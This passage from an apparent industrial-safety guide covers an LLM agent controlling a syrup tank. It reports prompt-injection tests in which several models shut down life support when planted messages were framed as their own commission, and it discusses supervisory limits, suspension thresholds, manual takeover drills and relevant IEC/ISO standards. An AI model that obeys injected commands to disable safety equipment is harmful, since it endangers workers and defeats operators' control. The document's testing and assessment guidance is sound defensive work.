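A new model can greatly change the injection results, but it does not require a new sequence search, because the limit on damage does not depend on the model. When the planted messages were presented as the agent's own commission, Habdank found that GPT-5.6 shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes, GPT-6 in one of 33, Grok 4.6 in all 15 and Grok 4.7 in all six. The improvement for GPT-6 may be smaller than it looks, since Habdank did not adapt the attacks to the newer models. An owner whose provider hosts the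 model should insist on a fixed version and notice of changes.

CISA and its partners also recommend setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI. At the syrup tank, the agent might be suspended after three refused commands in ten minutes. Operators need to practise taking over, so a supervisor can disconnect the agent partway through a batch, measure how long the operator takes to regain control, and check that no screen or procedure depended on the agent. Regular shifts without the agent help operators keep their manual skills.

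### Standards and the assessor's evidence

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. The consultancy Gofore (2025) reports that the standard's second edition, from 2010, was still current in November 2025 and that a third was in preparation. The case put to an assessor is simplest when no safety function depends on the agent, because the assessor can then judge the interlocks and the safety instrumented system by the usual methods.

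The agent still matters to that assessment because it can affect how often the safety functions have to act. IEC 61508 sets reliability targets differently for functions that act at most once a year and those that act more often. If a misled agent trips the level protection every week, the original calculation no longer applies. An owner also should not present a 1% bound from injection tests as a failure probability under the standard, because an attacker can choose the moment and keep trying.

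Guidance on AI is still developing. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, as at the syrup tank. The certification company Nemko summarises the report's main approaches as non-AI backup functions, supervisory limits on the AI's outputs, and voting among several models. A gateway with a state check is closest to the supervisory limits.

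A fuller series, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a guidance part that covers conventional safety functions around a system using AI. The series is also planned to cover how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI's notice. The part with worked examples was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The path to AI in safety systems is longer than people first expected, according to a talk abstract from the safety consultancy exida.

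IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control system security, divides networks into zones linked by controlled connections called conduits, and sets security levels according to the attacker's abilities. The gateway would control the conduit between the agent's zone and the PLCs. Most of the series predates LLM agents, and CISA and its partners note that current AI standards mainly address office IT. An assessor should therefore treat the agent as a computer that an outsider may control.

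For either kind of assessment, the owner should be able to produce:

- the approved command set, with its version number and the reason for each entry
- the hazard analysis, the state rules, and the name of the person who worked out the expected answers independently
- the results of the malformed-message tests and all the state cases, including failures and later corrections
- the worst sequences the search found, what the simulator leaves out, and which results engineers confirmed on real control hardware
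- the injection results for each input and harmful task, with the number of attempts, how the testers adapted, and the model's version
- harmful commands passed, valid commands refused, holds, escalations and times to act, from the same test
- proof that the agent has no other route to the controllers
- how often interlocks tripped after the agent's commands
- records of retests, alarms and manual-control exercises

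The assessor should also choose some cases without notice and watch the staff run them, including one in which the agent stops responding during filling.
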